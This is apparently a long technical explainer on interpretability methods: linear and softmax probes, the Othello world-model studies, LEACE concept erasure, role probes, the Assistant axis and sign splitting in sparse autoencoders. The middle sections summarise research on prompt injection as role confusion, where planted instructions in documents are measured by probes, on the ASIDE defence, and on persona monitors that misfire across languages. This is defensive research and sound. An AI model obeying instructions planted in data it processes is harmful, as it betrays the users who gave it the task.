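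One could instead train three probes, each distinguishing one class from the other two. The "low" and "high" probes work, but the "normal" probe fails because a single cut-off cannot separate the middle value from both ends. If the classes are equally common, the best weight for the "normal" probe is zero, so it outputs 1/3 for every activation. A researcher who trained only this probe might conclude that the model has no linear representation of normal pressure, even though the three values lie in order on a line.

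Picking the highest of the three separate outputs can still give the right answer. At an activation of 0, well-trained probes for "low" and "high" both output values close to 0, so the "normal" probe's constant 1/3 is the highest. The "normal" probe is useless only when used on its own, for example as an alarm.

Class means behave in a similar way. The mean for normal pressure is 0, and so is the mean of the other two classes together, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction. But assigning each activation to the class with the nearest mean works perfectly. The squared distance to a class mean *μₖ* is

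‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μₖ·h + ‖μₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of μₖ·h − ½‖μₖ‖². This score is linear in h, and its weights are the class mean. In the example, the three scores are −*h* − ½, 0 and *h* − ½. Multiplying them by 4 and adding 2 gives the softmax probe's scores.

Real classes seldom lie exactly on a line. If "normal" were slightly off the line, at (0, 0.2) in a plane, a separate probe could use the second coordinate to detect it, but this would work well only if the spread within each class were small compared with 0.2. *The Shape of Beliefs* found separate probes less effective at distinguishing one class from all the others, and used a softmax probe instead. Separate probes may have done worse there because the classes are points along a numerical scale, so most have neighbours on both sides.

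Training a separate probe for each class is still common. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains one each for true, false and neither, then combines their scores with a softmax. This should work as long as "neither" lies off the line between true and false, as it seemed to in the experiments with invented names.

### Inputs that belong to no class or to two

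The methods differ most on inputs unlike any in their training data. Suppose the mean activations of user, assistant and tool tokens are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The table compares a softmax probe that uses the nearest-mean scores with three separate probes, each with its cut-off halfway between its own class and the other two.

| Activation | Softmax probe | Separate probes | Nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
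| (3, 3) | user 50%, assistant 50% | user and assistant | user and assistant, both 3 away |
| (1, 1) | tool 69%, user 15%, assistant 15% | none | tool, 1.4 away |
| (9, 0) | user 100% | user | user, 6 away |

The softmax probe always divides 100 percent among its classes. For (3, 3), which has both the user's and the assistant's component, it gives the same output as for an input that could be either one. Separate probes can accept two classes or reject all of them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, treats these overlaps and gaps as a defect, which they are if every input must belong to exactly one class. If some inputs belong to none, the gaps may be useful, but their position depends on where the cut-offs happen to fall, because the probes were not trained on any examples of "none".

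Neither kind of probe flags (9, 0) as unusual, because a linear score keeps growing as an activation moves away from the boundary. A researcher can detect such an activation by setting a limit on how far a normal one may be from the nearest mean. But distance doesn't distinguish an input that belongs to two classes from one that belongs to none. If such inputs matter, it's safer to collect examples of them and give them a class of their own.

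### The Othello board

Probes can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong classes. The best-known case is the Othello model mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips every unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change distant squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the moves, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether its activations encoded the state of the board, they trained a softmax probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty.

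Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, reduced the error to 1.7 percent. They still misclassified about a quarter of squares on the random network, so they were not simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

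They also tested whether the model uses this representation. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The adjustment worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

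In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda examined individual neurons and found one that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 at odd moves, and to the reverse colors at even moves. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so the neuron was detecting the opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

This explains why the linear probes failed. The direction from white to black along the mine/yours axis reverses every turn, so black and white discs have the same average position on that axis over both players' turns. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from those two variables. It can still detect whether a square is occupied. About 53 percent of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed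 the colour of the rest would be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear probes were between 75 and 80 percent accurate, so they probably learned little about colour.

Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained a single probe for all moves with the classes mine, yours and empty. The table shows accuracy at several layers, numbered from 0.

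| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

With the mine/yours labels, the linear probe beat the nonlinear one at every layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that black/white probes stayed near 75 percent accuracy at every layer, while the mine/yours probe worked even in a one-layer model.

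Garg tested how accurate a probe could be without information about flipped discs. A classifier given only who had played on each square, and when, was right about 80 percent of the time with either black/white or mine/yours labels. The linear black/white probe scored lower, at 74.5 percent, while the mine/yours probe scored 98.6 percent. Scoring that high therefore requires information about which discs have been flipped, and a linear probe can read that information only with the mine/yours labels.

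Interventions became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the model's activations at each layer, with no gradient descent:

| Change to one square | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Nanda's write-up describes the three classes of each square with two directions. One is the difference between the weights for the two colours, and the other is the weights for "empty" minus the average of those for the two colours. Two directions are enough because adding the same amount to all three class scores doesn't change the softmax. Nanda and colleagues also compared the "empty" direction with the vector that the first layer's attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens) write when someone plays on the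 square. The average cosine was −0.862, so the model represents an empty square roughly as the reverse of a played one.

Before this result, according to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear representation. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move, although a spectator would naturally classify the discs as black and white.

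If researchers may relabel a variable until a linear probe works, the claim that models represent things linearly becomes very hard to refute. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it is one simple rule for all 64 squares, it follows from the symmetry of the game, and adding the resulting vectors changes the model's moves as predicted. The comparison of odd and even moves is also a useful test elsewhere. If a linear probe fails on a whole dataset, researchers can train a separate probe for each condition, such as affirmative and negated statements, and check whether the probes' directions are opposite.

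### Removing a variable with several values

Researchers sometimes want to remove a variable from a model's activations, either to stop a classifier from using it or to see what the model does without it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class of the variable has the same mean activation. This holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a softmax probe, and more generally for losses that are convex in the probe's scores.

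One half of the proof rests on averaging. For a convex loss, replacing every activation with the mean of its class can only lower a linear probe's expected loss. If all the class means are equal, the probe then gives the same answer for everything, so it cannot have done better than the best constant guess. For the other half, start from a softmax probe that ignores the activation and outputs each class's frequency. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class *k* is

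(frequency of class k) × (μ − μₖ)

where *μ* is the overall mean. If *μₖ* differs from *μ*, the slope isn't zero, so a small change in the weights improves the probe.

This theorem applies to both earlier failures, because normal pressure had the same mean as low and high pressure combined, and black discs had the same mean as white ones.

The theorem limits a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose class A is always at 0, while class B is at −1 three quarters of the time and at 3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. But if the classes are equally common, labeling every value above −0.5 as A and the rest as B is correct 87.5 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which would be 0.75 here.

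To remove a variable linearly, one therefore has to make all the class means equal. The differences between the K class means and the overall mean span at most K − 1 dimensions, so that is the most one needs to remove. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps the part along the differences between class means, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The simpler formula h − (h·v)v, which removed the sentiment direction in an earlier experiment, is not always equivalent. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for two classes, projecting out a steering vector matches LEACE if the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

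Removing the direction of one class is not enough. Put the means of user, assistant and tool tokens at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and remove the user direction, which is the first coordinate:

| Class | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Assistant | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 1.73) |
| Tool | (−1, −1.73) | (0, −1.73) |

Assistant and tool tokens are as far apart as before. If the classes are equally common, a separate probe for "user" now fails, because the user mean equals the mean of the assistant and tool tokens combined. A softmax probe can still identify user tokens, because their mean lies on a line between the other two. Removing the variable requires removing both dimensions.

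Belrose and colleagues tried to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Removing so many dimensions makes it hard to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour comes from losing the parts of speech.

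"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" also applies its method to part of speech at every layer of larger models, fitting each layer after erasing part of speech from the one before. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relies heavily on linearly readable part-of-speech information.

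Even a complete linear erasure can leave the variable available to a later softmax. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled red, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled blue. Both labels have a mean activation of (0, 0), so a linear probe cannot beat a constant guess. But a softmax classifier with four classes can learn which quadrant an activation is in, and the quadrant determines the label. Ravfogel and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a classifier with only two classes cannot leak the label this way. A language model's output is a softmax over many thousands of tokens, so that guarantee doesn't cover it.

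Nonlinear classifiers can recover even more. In a test reported by *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE removed one of 300 dimensions to erase a label with two values, but a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting the label fell only from 88.0 to 84.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. A nonlinear erasure method called FaRM reduced the accuracy to 53.7 percent, but left only 264 dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that most earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees. Its method trains a network to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the variable but can be combined with the variable to reconstruct the original activation.

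Linear erasure may do little in the Othello model. Because activations for black and white discs have roughly the same mean, erasing the difference between the means with LEACE would hardly change the activations, and a nonlinear probe could still read the colours. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a stricter condition, which requires equal means within each group defined by the task. If black's turns and white's turns were separate groups, the two colours would have very different means within each group, and equalising those means would remove the mine/yours axis.

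## How do models represent who is speaking?

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. The software that runs the model inserts special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and which role it has. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool. The roles vary between models; OpenAI's harmony format, for example, also has a developer role for instructions such as what style to write in. Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so "reasoning" and "assistant" are mutually exclusive only if researchers define them as separate categories.

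In a standard model, the word "tomato" has the same embedding in a user's question as in a web page returned by a tool. (An embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up for a token before its first layer.) Later layers have to combine the word with information from the role markers.

### Separating the label from the style

In ordinary conversations, a message's style correlates with its role. Users ask questions, assistants explain things, and tools return web pages or tables. A probe trained on such conversations could score very well at detecting user messages by recognising questions rather than the user role.

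Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, designed role probes to avoid this problem. They placed each of 250 passages of web text under five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Each passage was 1,024 tokens long, which gave 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens for each model. They then trained a softmax probe to predict the role from the activation of a single token, excluding the role markers themselves. Every passage appears under every role, so its topic and style carry no information about the role. Its position could have revealed the role, because an assistant's answer comes after a block of reasoning, so they put random filler before the passages in the other roles too.

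Ye and colleagues found that models often represent text by the role it sounds like rather than by its label. The label may still be present in the activations. Suppose a user label adds (1, 0), a tool label subtracts it, and a chatty style adds (3, 4). A probe trained to distinguish the labels on web passages that are never chatty learns the weights (1, 0). Chatty text with a tool label has the activation (2, 4), so the probe classifies it as user text. The weights (4, −3) would cancel the style and give −4 for this text and +4 for the same text with a user label. But nothing in the training passages would lead the probe to those weights, because the style never occurs in them.

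### What userness measures

The userness of a token is the probability that a role probe assigns to "user". Systemness, toolness and the rest are defined the same way. Because a softmax probe's outputs add up to one, userness also depends on the scores for the other roles. The table shows three sets of probe scores and the resulting probabilities.

| Scores for system, user, assistant, tool | System | User | Assistant | Tool |
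|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 2 | 6% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
| 0, 2, 0, 4 | 2% | 12% | 2% | 85% |
| 0, 2, 0, no tool class | 11% | 79% | 11% | – |

Userness falls from 44 to 12 percent between the first row and the second, although only the tool score has changed. Lowering the other three scores by 2 would have produced the same probabilities, so we can't tell from a fall in userness whether a text has become less like a user's message or more like a tool's output. The ratio of the user probability to the system probability stays at about 7.4 in every row, which makes it more informative here.

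In the third row, the probe has no tool class, and userness rises to 79 percent. Ye and colleagues sometimes leave out some of the five roles, so their userness figures are comparable only between probes that use the same roles.

### Testing a role probe

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) applied the recipe to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They held the text of 700 web documents constant while changing the role, using 630 for fitting and 70 for validation. They trained a softmax probe, with every role weighted equally, on activations from layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Gemma.

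Gupta and Tembey then used the probe for a task it had not been trained on. Each prompt gave the model a document to process, such as a support ticket to summarise. For each model, 2,000 documents contained an instruction that the user had not given, and 1,000 were ordinary. Each document's score was the average systemness of up to 16 of its tokens, all of which had the user label. They also recorded whether the model followed the instruction, but did not use these outcomes to train the probe or compute the score.

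The table gives the AUROC for telling documents with such an instruction from ordinary ones.

| Comparison | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed, against ordinary documents | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Instruction not followed, against ordinary documents | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Both groups together, against ordinary documents | 0.707 | 0.770 |

The first two rows suggest that followed instructions tend to have higher systemness than the others, clearly in Qwen but only slightly in Gemma. Measuring how well systemness predicts whether a model will follow an instruction would require an AUROC that compares these two groups directly, which can't be calculated from the table.

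The wording of the documents may explain part of the difference. Gupta and Tembey rewrote 234 of the 569 documents in Gemma's "followed" group to make the model comply, compared with 53 of 800 for Qwen. They call the systemness test exploratory because Ye and colleagues used userness and reasoning scores for their predictions.

### Putting the label into the embedding

A standard model has to build its representation of the label over several layers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares activations for instructions and for user text in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when two sets of activations have the same distribution. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the embeddings, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and then declined. The two sets overlapped at every layer.

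The 0.61 must come from the different words in the two kinds of text, not from the label, because an embedding depends only on the token. Some of the discrepancy in later layers probably comes from the different words too.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels each token at the input as part of either an instruction, which the model should carry out, or data, which it should only process. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For a data token, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The dot product of these two pairs is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Each token in the vocabulary therefore has two possible embeddings, which are equally long and at right angles. The rotation adds no trainable parameters.

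A rotation of 180 degrees would have made the data embedding the exact negative of the instruction embedding. Zverev and colleagues mention that further rotations could encode more than two roles. For example, rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees would arrange four roles as two antipodal pairs at right angles. A toy network can also store four mutually exclusive features this way.

Right angles don't guarantee that a linear probe can separate all instruction tokens from all data tokens. If the average embedding were zero, it would still be zero after the rotation, and no linear probe could achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. In practice the probes worked very well. Zverev and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts in which individual words did not give the answer away:

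| Version | Probe accuracy at the embeddings | Probe accuracy in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with special tokens around each part | not yet reliable | reliable after several layers |
| Learned offset added to every data embedding | 100% | falls to about the standard level |
| Rotated data embeddings | 100% | highest of the three |

They also measured whether models act on the distinction. A model's separation score is high if it follows an extra instruction placed among its instructions but ignores the same instruction placed in the data. Across six models, rotation raised this score over the standard version by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The quality of ordinary answers changed little, except that Mistral did worse on one of two measures.

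The learned offset did not consistently improve the separation score, even though probes could read it perfectly at the embeddings. There is direct evidence that the model uses the label when it is encoded by rotation. When Zverev and colleagues used unrotated embeddings for an extra instruction in the data, the model followed that instruction almost twice as often.

The method requires software that can distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. An email program can do this, but a general chatbot may receive both in one message. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so it is uncertain how well the separation would last through a long conversation.

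### The label and the character

The software gives each message exactly one role label, such as "assistant", but the model can play a mixture of characters, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour or activations. If a developer tells a model to talk like a pirate, the character changes but the reply is still labelled "assistant". The label and the character are easy to confuse because researchers often write "Assistant", with a capital letter, for the helpful character that chat models play by default.

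Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents how close a model is to its default character. They listed 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. With 240 questions, this gave 1,200 replies per character. Another language model judged how fully each reply adopted the character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies, did the same for replies in the default character, and computed

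axis = mean for the default Assistant − mean of the fully played characters

The same formula would produce an axis for any character, such as the pirate. Stronger evidence comes from the top principal component of the character vectors, which Lu and colleagues computed without the default replies. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The default Assistant lay 3 percent of the range from one end of this component, but well inside the range on the next nine components.

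Some of this agreement may come from how the character vectors were constructed. They included separate averages for replies that only partly adopted a character and still identified the speaker as an AI. These averages add variation between Assistant-like replies and full role-play, which is what the axis measures.

The far end of the axis holds many characters, including tricksters, bohemians, hermits, ghosts and leviathans, which have little in common except being unlike a helpful assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant, Qwen's replies tended to describe a human life, Gemma's usually came from nonhuman characters, and Llama's were split evenly between the two.

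The axis therefore resembles "about an animal" more than "male or female". A low value shows that the model is playing some other character, but not which one. Distinguishing the characters takes more directions. Accounting for 70 percent of the variation among them takes between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model.

One way to focus on the differences between characters is to subtract what they share. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) does this for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor, by subtracting the average of all six vectors from each. If the resulting vectors are equally long, the subtraction alone makes their pairwise cosines average −0.2, so slightly negative cosines would not show that the occupations are opposites.

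The Assistant and the other characters are not mutually exclusive either. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT when it answered as the default Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog), or wrote a story. One latent, which makes replies validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four characters.

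With one exception, the latents for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2 percent of the stories. The model also writes its stories under the assistant label, so these latents can't simply be detecting it. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a character the model plays keeps much of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story does not. They tested only four characters, but report that the main findings also hold in Llama-3.1-8B.

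Danilov and colleagues also computed a difference in means between the Assistant and the played characters, which they treat as a measuring scale rather than the one true Assistant direction. Results from other languages support this caution. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference, since the cosine between two independent runs was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

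Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 despite its large share of web pages. Each axis is the difference between an average for the default Assistant and an average for other characters, so a low cosine doesn't show which of the two differs between languages.

A threshold chosen in English may not work in other languages either. Yoo and colleagues projected the average default activation for each language onto the English axis and compared it with a threshold set from English replies using Lu and colleagues' method. Only the English average was above the threshold. A monitor using this threshold would classify the average default reply in each of the other 30 languages as a departure from the Assistant.

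## Why do sparse dictionaries split one axis into two latents?

The Assistant axis is a single direction because Lu and colleagues computed it as the difference between two averages. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't given such a contrast, and its coefficients can't be negative. When activations vary in both directions along an axis, an SAE often learns two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for each side. This sign splitting can happen whether or not the model represents the two sides as separate features.

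### A minus sign needs a second direction

Suppose a variable moves activations along a unit direction *d* by an amount *s*, which can be positive or negative. A latent with direction *d* can add 5*d* to the reconstruction, but it can't add −5*d*, because that would take a coefficient of −5 and coefficients can't be negative. Another latent, with direction −*d*, has to add it using a positive coefficient.

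In principle, several latents could share the job. If *d* is (1, 0), the directions (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each with a coefficient of 5, add up to (−5, 0). But their coefficients total 10, while a single latent pointing along −*d* needs only 5. Because every direction has length one, the total can never be less than 5, and it equals 5 only if all the active latents point exactly along −*d*. The sparsity penalty therefore favours an exact opposite, which gives the code

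z₊ = ReLU(s)

z₋ = ReLU(−s)

s d = z₊ d + z₋ (−d)

The best code never uses both latents on the same token. If the coefficients on *d* and −*d* were 8 and 3, the sum would be 5*d*, and lowering both by 3 would give the same sum while reducing the penalty from 11 to 5. With at most one latent active, the total penalty is the size of *s*, the same as for one signed latent. Splitting an axis therefore doesn't make the code less sparse, and the penalty doesn't discourage it.

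Splitting an axis into two latents uses an extra dictionary entry. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction *p* of all features come in exactly opposite pairs, a dictionary that needs H non-negative latents would need only H(1 − p/2) signed ones. If a tenth of the features were in pairs, the dictionary would shrink from 32,768 latents to about 31,130. Nobody knows the value of *p* for a language model. Wieciech and colleagues also found that the two sides of a signed latent seldom have recognizably opposite meanings, so much of the reduction may come from unrelated features that lie on the same line.

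Sign splitting is older than SAEs. Kong and Fowlkes (2017), in *Energy-Based Spherical Sparse Coding*, describe a 2016 finding by Shang and colleagues that image networks with ReLU units tend to learn filters, the small patterns they detect across an image, in pairs where one is the negative of the other. For example, a filter for edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right might be paired with a filter for the reverse. When Shang and colleagues kept both the positive and negative responses of each filter, they could halve the number of filters.

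Kong and Fowlkes also show that the two designs can compute the same thing. A common signed activation function sets values between −t and t to zero and moves all others towards zero by *t*. It equals

ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(−s − t)

Soft thresholding with *t* = 1 turns 5, 0.5 and −5 into 4, 0 and −4. Two non-negative units with opposite directions, one for positive values and one for negative, can therefore represent the same output as one signed unit. Kong and Fowlkes still give their classifier a separate weight for each side, because a filter and its negative don't always have opposite visual meanings.

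### One latent or two?

An SAE can avoid the split by moving its offset to one end of the axis, as the one-ended code did in the earlier example with two clusters. That code had the lowest penalty when the more common class was at the offset. Dorrell derives a general rule for data on a single line.

Suppose each activation is a number *x*, the offset is *b*, and the penalty is small enough that the reconstruction is almost exact. On a line, a direction of length one is either +1 or −1, so the coefficients for *x* must add up to at least |x − b|, its distance from the offset. The best offset therefore minimizes the average distance to the data. Moving the offset slightly to the right increases its distance from every point on its left and decreases its distance from every point on its right by the same amount. The average stops falling when half the data are on each side, so the best offset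 is the median.

If more than half the data sit at the lowest value, or more than half at the highest, the median is at that value too. All the other points are then on the same side of it, so one latent is enough. Otherwise there are points on both sides, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions. In Dorrell's analysis, a small clump of extreme values doesn't justify a third latent, because a coefficient of 100 adds 100 to the sparsity penalty whichever latent carries it. When Dorrell optimised ten latents on data of this kind, only two became active.

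Applying this rule to a variable such as truth is an inference that holds only under the same idealised assumptions. The table assigns −1 to false statements, 0 to text that makes no claim and +1 to true statements. It shows the average penalty for three invented mixes of text.

| False | No claim | True | Offset at −1 | Offset at 0 | Offset at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
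| 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the variable has only two values. The best offset is at the common value, true, and the SAE needs one latent, which is active on false statements. The same goes for any strictly two-valued variable. Its single latent fires on the rarer value, and the commoner value becomes the absence of that latent. (If the two are equally common, every offset from one value to the other gives the same penalty.)

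The second row is closer to ordinary text, most of which is neither true nor false. Here the best offset is in the middle, and the SAE needs one latent for truth and another for falsehood, like the two detectors in the opening example.

The third row has the same three values, but more than half the text is true. One latent is again enough, with a coefficient of 1 for text that makes no claim and 2 for false statements. A researcher might take it for a falsehood detector and be puzzled that it also responds to text that makes no claim, such as a shopping list. As in the example with two clusters, the model is the same and only the mix of text has changed.

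In practice, values form clusters rather than single points. The median then falls inside the largest cluster, with some data on either side, so strictly the variable needs two latents even if it has only two values. But Dorrell also shows that adding a latent doesn't help if every reconstruction error is already smaller than a threshold set by the penalty, so one latent can still be best for two tight clusters.

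Text without a claim may not lie on the true–false line, as the experiments with invented names suggested. When the data span more than one dimension and an SAE has as many latents as it can use, its best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. It then needs one latent for each ray from the offset that contains data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane, and only four became active, one for each arm.

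The dictionary's offset can hide a pair of opposites. For example, true statements might lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and text without a claim, which makes up more than half of the data, at (0, 1). The best offset is then (0, 1), and the latents for true and false point along (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which are at right angles. A researcher who searched the dictionary for opposite directions would miss this pair.

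### Opposite pairs among dense latents

At most half of a dataset can lie strictly on one side of its median. Under Dorrell's rule, each latent in a pair should therefore be active on no more than half of all tokens, although the two together could be active on nearly all of them. Most SAE latents are active much less often, but some, called dense latents, are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. For some time it was unclear whether dense latents represented anything in the model or were a by-product of training.

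Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied them mainly in a published set of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave each latent *i* an antipodality score, which is the largest value, over all other latents *j*, of

cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here *u* is a latent's row in the encoder matrix and *d* is its direction in the decoder. For example, cosines of −0.97 and −0.96 give a score of 0.93. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, because the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues found no such copies.

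Most latents that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was similar in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma and in SAEs with a different activation function. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same kind of latent, reports that most of these latents have an opposite partner and that the two are never active together, as expected of the two halves of a split axis.

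To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

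The experiment is good evidence that the activations vary along these axes on a large share of tokens. Like the removal of the sentiment direction, it can't show whether the model has one variable or two on each axis. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues also trained SAEs that allowed negative coefficients, and that the opposite pairs disappeared. So the axes come from the model, but the usual ban on negative coefficients splits each one into two latents. As with the antipodal pairs in toy models, this doesn't prove that the two ends of an axis have opposite meanings.

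Some dense pairs do seem to represent a single quantity. In layer 25, the combined activation of one pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair makes the model's predictions more certain. Other dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Although distance has no opposite values as truth does, an SAE with its offset at the median distance would still divide the axis into two latents, one for tokens nearer than the median and one for tokens further away.

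The exact axes may be partly arbitrary too. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense variables are so often active together that a mixture of them can reconstruct the activations as well as the variables themselves. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are only noisy sums of many rarer features.

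### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often changes when the topic does. The topics themselves differ from one text to the next, as in these examples from Sun and colleagues:

| Pair | Text | One latent | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | First | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
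| Layer 12 | Second | Healthcare | A press conference |
| Layer 13 | First | Children's mental health | Mentions of a podcast |
| Layer 13 | Second | A company's promotions | Financial measures |

Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that the model may use such an axis as a register to track which idea in the current text is active, assigning ideas to its two ends anew in each text.

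They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair was active. The model then continued the passage unsteered, steered towards one latent, and steered towards the other. To steer, they first removed the activations' components along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

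Sun and colleagues found that when steering changed a continuation's verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5 percent of the time for the layer 13 pair in the table and 76.5 percent of the time for another pair in layer 12. Steering with no real effect should score about 50 percent, because random changes would go either way equally often. The measure leaves out continuations whose verdict stayed the same, so it doesn't show how often steering works.

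The judge did much worse when it compared the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. Across the eleven highest-scoring pairs, 53 to 80 percent of its verdicts were unclear with these phrases, compared with 2 to 5 percent with phrases from the same text. The steered continuations therefore had little in common with what the latents responded to in other texts.

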